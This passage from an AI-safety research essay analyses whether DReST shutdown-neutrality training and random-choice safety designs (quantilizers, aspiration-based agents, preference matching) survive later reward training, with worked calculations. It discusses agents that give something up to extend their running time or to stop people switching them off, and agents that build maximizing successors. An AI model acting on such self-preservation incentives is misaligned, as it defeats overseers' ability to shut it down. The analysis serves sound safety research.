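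Their measure of usefulness also leaves out the value an agent loses by sometimes choosing the less valuable length, a loss that Thorstad's objection could cover. The measure compares an agent's result with the best possible result for the length it chose. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4. A DReST agent that chooses each length half the time and always gets the best coin for that length scores 100% on usefulness but collects an average of 3, while an agent that always takes the long run and gets its coin collects 4.

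This particular loss might not occur after deployment, where the agent is supposed to choose between gambles rather than guaranteed lengths. But a neutral agent would still lose something in the speech task, where leaving the timing alone lowers the expected score from 6.5 to 6.0, or about 8%. An agent can't satisfy Neutrality without accepting losses of this kind, so they would remain even if DReST training itself had no drawbacks. The experiments are good evidence that DReST doesn't make simple agents less skilled, but they don't show how much less useful work an advanced agent would do if it declined to extend its own running time.

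### Later training on ordinary reward

If developers replace DReST with ordinary reward, its correction for choosing one length too often disappears.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a short run that earns a reward of 0.7 or a long run that earns 1. If REINFORCE trained it with a separate score for each option and a learning rate of 0.1, it would choose the long run 90% of the time after about 220 trials and 99% of the time after about 1,800. A language model would change at a different speed but in the same direction. A KL penalty toward the DReST-trained model would slow the change and preserve some of the randomness. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy would choose the long run about 95% of the time. With a strength of 0.01, it would choose the long run almost always.

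Later training could also weaken Neutrality without offering a direct choice between lengths. Tasks like the speech example would reward the agent for giving something up to stay active. If the new tasks gave the agent no influence over its shutdown time, reward would not directly affect how it chooses between lengths. But changes to the network could still shift that choice, and the new reward would not correct the shift. The mixture could also drift even if all lengths were rewarded equally.

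Cullen and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this problem by adding clear ways for the agent to affect how long it runs to the training tasks developers already plan to use, then applying DReST to those tasks. The correction would then stay in place throughout reward training. Developers would have to repeat each task without letting the agent distinguish it from earlier attempts, and estimate the best result for each run length. Small errors in those estimates would matter little with enough repetitions, but hiding earlier attempts could be difficult if the agent can save files or check the date.

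The researchers don't report training a DReST agent further on ordinary reward, and they don't list such a test in their plans for future work. Their results show that the mixture carries over to new tasks when training has stopped. More training might weaken the mixture, or make agents more willing again to give something up for more time, but the results don't show by how much.

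## Would other safety designs that rely on mixtures survive training?

Quantilizers, aspiration-based agents and preference-matching models all choose at random by design. They would probably stop doing so if developers later trained the whole agent on ordinary reward, which pushes each of them toward the highest-scoring option. The mixture can last if a sampler outside the trained policy makes the random choice, or if training keeps using an objective that makes the mixture the best policy.

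### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans human experts would propose. It ranks the actions by a score, keeps the highest-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, keeping their original relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Random choice protects against errors in the score, because an action with a mistakenly high score is only one of many the agent might take.

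Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and h(a) its harm, which is never negative. The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it takes each of them with probability D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ [D(a)/q] × h(a), summed over the kept actions, ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a), summed over all actions.

The sum on the right is the trusted distribution's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

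Suppose 1,000 traders each write a plan, and one of the plans would cause a crash costing $10 million. Picking a plan at random has an expected harm of $10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest predicted profit. If the dangerous plan is among them, the quantilizer has a 1% chance of picking it, and the expected harm is $100,000, ten times as much. If the dangerous plan has the highest predicted profit, a maximizer picks it every time.

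This bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of five successive steps separately, with q = 0.1, a disaster that requires all five steps could be up to 100,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but there are many more plans to rank than single actions.

The quantilizer's guarantee comes from how it samples plans, and training on the same score removes it. If developers train a network to imitate the quantilizer, so that it picks each of the 100 plans 1% of the time, and then use REINFORCE to raise predicted profit, the network ends up choosing the top plan almost every time. The trusted distribution chose that plan nearly 1,000 times less often. Repeated imitation has the same effect. If developers use the quantilizer's choices as the next trusted distribution, the second round keeps ten plans and the third keeps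 one.

A KL penalty toward the trusted distribution gives a weaker version of the guarantee. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength b, the best policy's probability of taking any action is at most exp(1/b) times that action's probability under the trusted distribution. Keeping this factor to ten or less requires b to be at least 0.43. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use values from 0.01 to 0.1 when training on human preferences. At 0.1 the guaranteed factor is about 22,000, and at 0.01 it is about 3 × 10^43, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

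Developers could instead train on the score while capping each action's probability at D(a)/q. The best policy under that cap is the quantilizer, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. Training that enforced the cap would also restore the mixture after a disturbance.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how a designer would choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Hard tasks make this worse. If only one trusted plan in a million would work, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm.

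*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. One of the 100 trading plans might be to write a program that maximizes profit. The bound covers this case, because the quantilizer picks such plans at most ten times as often as the traders propose them, but this is reassuring only if the traders rarely propose them.

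Random choice can help even without a trusted distribution, provided that errors in the score are rare. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose the observed reward is false in 1% of states, and at least 10% of states have a true reward of 0.9 or more out of 1. Then at most a tenth of the states with an observed reward of 0.9 or more have a false reward, so the agent earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. A maximizer could settle permanently in a state with a high observed reward but a true reward of 0.

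### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum, to avoid the extreme actions that can result from maximizing a flawed measure. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for such agents. The user states which expected totals are acceptable, for example ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each.

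When there is only one measure, the agent first picks an action freely, perhaps because it looks safest. If that action would miss the target, the agent mixes in a second action that misses in the other direction. Suppose a machine should make four parts an hour on average. Its slow setting makes three and its fast setting makes eight, and the agent prefers the slow one because it causes less wear. The agent needs a probability p of using the slow setting such that

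3p + 8(1 − p) = 4,

which gives p = 0.8. Any other probability misses the target. At 70% the machine averages 4.5 parts, and at 90% it averages 3.5. If the agent instead earned one point per part, every shift toward the fast setting would raise its reward, and training would end at eight parts an hour.

The target applies to the agent's average output, so the training reward has to depend on that average too. If the reward instead penalized each hour's squared distance from four parts, the penalty would be 1 for a slow hour and 16 for a fast one, so the agent would always use the slow setting and average three parts. One option is to multiply each hour's output by the target minus the agent's recent average. If the agent uses the slow setting 60% of the time, it averages five parts, so the reward is −3 for a slow hour and −8 for a fast one, and training makes slow hours more common. If it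 uses the slow setting 90% of the time, it averages 3.5 parts, so the rewards are 1.5 and 4, and training makes fast hours more common.

The 80% mixture is therefore stable, but only if the agent credits each reward to the current choice alone. An agent that also considered how each choice affects later averages would always use the slow setting, which earns 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 an hour, while meeting the target earns nothing.

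The algorithm needs no such reward, because it is a planner that calculates p from a model of its environment. Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could supply the estimates it needs, and they report promising early experiments with a single measure. Training would then change the estimates, but a fixed rule would still set the probability. If the fast setting really made ten parts, the agent would average 4.4 instead of 4, missing the target but not going to an extreme.

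An agent that aims for an average can hit it by mixing extremes. If asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature, it could in principle randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Dima and colleagues' algorithm updates its target after every step and leaves the agent free to favor safer actions, such as avoiding situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable, or staying close to a default policy. They advise against fully optimizing any of these safety criteria, since that could also have unintended consequences.

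A modest target can still conflict with what people want. An agent that has to make four parts an hour has a reason to stop anyone from switching off the machine. The target limits how much the agent tries to produce, but not what it does to make sure it produces that much.

Random choice also matters less here than in a quantilizer. If a medium setting made exactly four parts, the agent could use it every time and still meet its target. If the user accepted anything from 3.5 to 4.5 parts, any probability from 70% to 90% would work, so a reward for staying in that range would not correct drift within it.

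### Preference matching

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a question and 40% prefer answer B. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a model to give A 60% of the time, so that training doesn't erase the minority's view. They apply this only to questions that depend on opinion or taste.

Developers usually turn such preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the reward gap between two answers equal to the log-odds that people prefer the first. A 60/40 split gives a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.405. The table shows how often the best policy gives answer A under each objective.

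| Objective | Reference model 50/50 | Reference model 90/10 | Reference model 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KL penalty, b = 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% |
| KL penalty, b = 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 87% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme cases preference collapse. A larger majority makes collapse more severe. Slocum and colleagues calculate that when 80% of people prefer one of two answers, a model with b = 0.1 and a reference that favors neither answer gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

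Both papers attribute the collapse to the KL penalty, while Sinha and colleagues attribute it to expected reward and argue that the penalty opposes the collapse. The table supports Sinha and colleagues when the reference is even, since removing the penalty makes the result more extreme. But a lopsided reference adds its own bias, which can reverse the majority at b = 1.

Dymetman explains collapse by comparing two policies, and the comparison shows why a small b is so harmful. As b shrinks, the difference in the policies' distance from the reference stays fixed, but the difference in their reward is multiplied by 1/b. Always giving A earns 0.16 more reward than a 60/40 split but is 0.67 further from an even reference, so it scores higher overall whenever b is below about 0.24.

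Xiao and colleagues derive the term that would produce exactly 60/40. They add R(π) to each answer's reward r, where π is the model's probability of giving that answer. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r + R(π) + π × R′(π) must be the same for every answer. For the model to match preferences, r must also equal log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives a differential equation with the solution

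R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with constants don't affect which policy is best, which leaves −log π. Its average is the policy's entropy, so preference matching is an entropy bonus with a strength of exactly 1. The 60/40 mixture is stable, like other mixtures under an entropy bonus, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward model doubled the gap between the two answers' rewards, the model would settle at giving the preferred answer 69% of the time instead of 60%.

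When Xiao and colleagues first applied the method to text, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produced gibberish. Its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. An entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over all possible texts, and nearly all of them are meaningless. OPT-1.3B can write about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. If one in 10²⁰ made sense, sensible texts would need a reward about 46 higher than gibberish to appear half the time.

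Their solution applies the entropy bonus only to texts whose probability under the reference model is above a cutoff, and a KL penalty to the rest. On Llama-2-7B, the best version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 13% to 30%, depending on b. The match was still far from exact, and at b = 1 the answers became more than twice as long. The cutoff can also exclude a minority view from the bonus. If B had a reference probability of 1% and fell below the cutoff, while A stayed above it, B would make up only 0.7% of the cases where the model gave either answer.

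Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus of strength a and a pull toward the reference of strength b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a model trained from a 90/10 reference gives A 65% of the time, which is much closer to people's preferences than either KL result. In tests on Mistral-7B, the split produced more varied text with less loss of quality than raising the temperature. Quality fell as the entropy bonus approached full matching, so an intermediate setting worked best.

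One reason may be that some disagreement is noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they used, and that much of this was probably random error. If 40% of raters get a fact wrong, matching them makes the model wrong 40% of the time, while favoring the majority corrects the error. Developers would have to separate differences of opinion from mistakes before choosing what to match. Even on matters of opinion, someone who asks once gets only one view, and an answer that describes both might serve them better.

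Training a model to win comparisons against another model doesn't reliably preserve a mixture. Each model's reward is the share of people who prefer its answer. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the only equilibrium is for both models to give A every time. The equilibrium is a mixture only when no answer beats all the others, for example when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth function of these preference shares can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy. Even where a mixed equilibrium exists, two models that learn gradually may circle it without settling on it, as players do in matching pennies.

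A more recent proposal lets developers set the split directly. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) maximize reward while requiring the model's answers to stay close to a chosen distribution of perspectives. A second language model, the judge, classifies the perspective each answer expresses. In their experiments, this method raised reward on one cultural value while moving the model's answers on another closer to the target. Because the target covers a few perspectives instead of every possible text, it doesn't reward gibberish. But the method relies on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misclassified a tenth of A answers as B, a model that seemed to be at 60/40 would really be at about 67/33.

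### Outside samplers and learned mixtures

Quantilizers and aspiration-based planners get their randomness from a sampler outside the trained policy. Preference matching and DReST, the reward in the shutdown design, rely on the training objective to create the mixture.

Foster's tests with a random-number tool showed that an outside sampler can be very accurate. Reward training doesn't alter the sampler's code, but it can change the options the sampler chooses from. Suppose a model proposes ten plans and a program picks one at random. If developers reward the model for the score of the chosen plan, it can learn to propose ten near-copies of the highest-scoring plan. The program still picks each copy 10% of the time, but the choice no longer makes any difference. Developers could prevent this by keeping the model that proposes plans out of reward training. Similarly, random inspection lasts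 only if the inspector isn't learning from its own reward.

A learned mixture doesn't need a separate program, and training corrects it when it drifts, but only while the objective that produced it stays in place. If developers dropped the entropy bonus from the 60/40 model and continued training on reward alone, the model would move toward always giving A, just as a DReST agent would move toward whichever run length earned more reward.

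Developers could also combine the two approaches by having a program choose the perspective at random and tell the model which one to express. This works only if the model can follow the instruction, and Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training damages that ability. They trained three models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly failed to take the other side even when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left most of the models' default preferences in place.

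Rewarding the model for expressing whichever perspective the program picks would help preserve this ability. Each instruction would then have its own best answer, so maximizing reward would support the 60/40 split instead of eroding it. This solution wouldn't work for the shutdown design, which depends on the agent itself having no preference between shorter and longer runs. An agent that follows an outside coin flip in training could still prefer the longer run when no one tells it which to choose.
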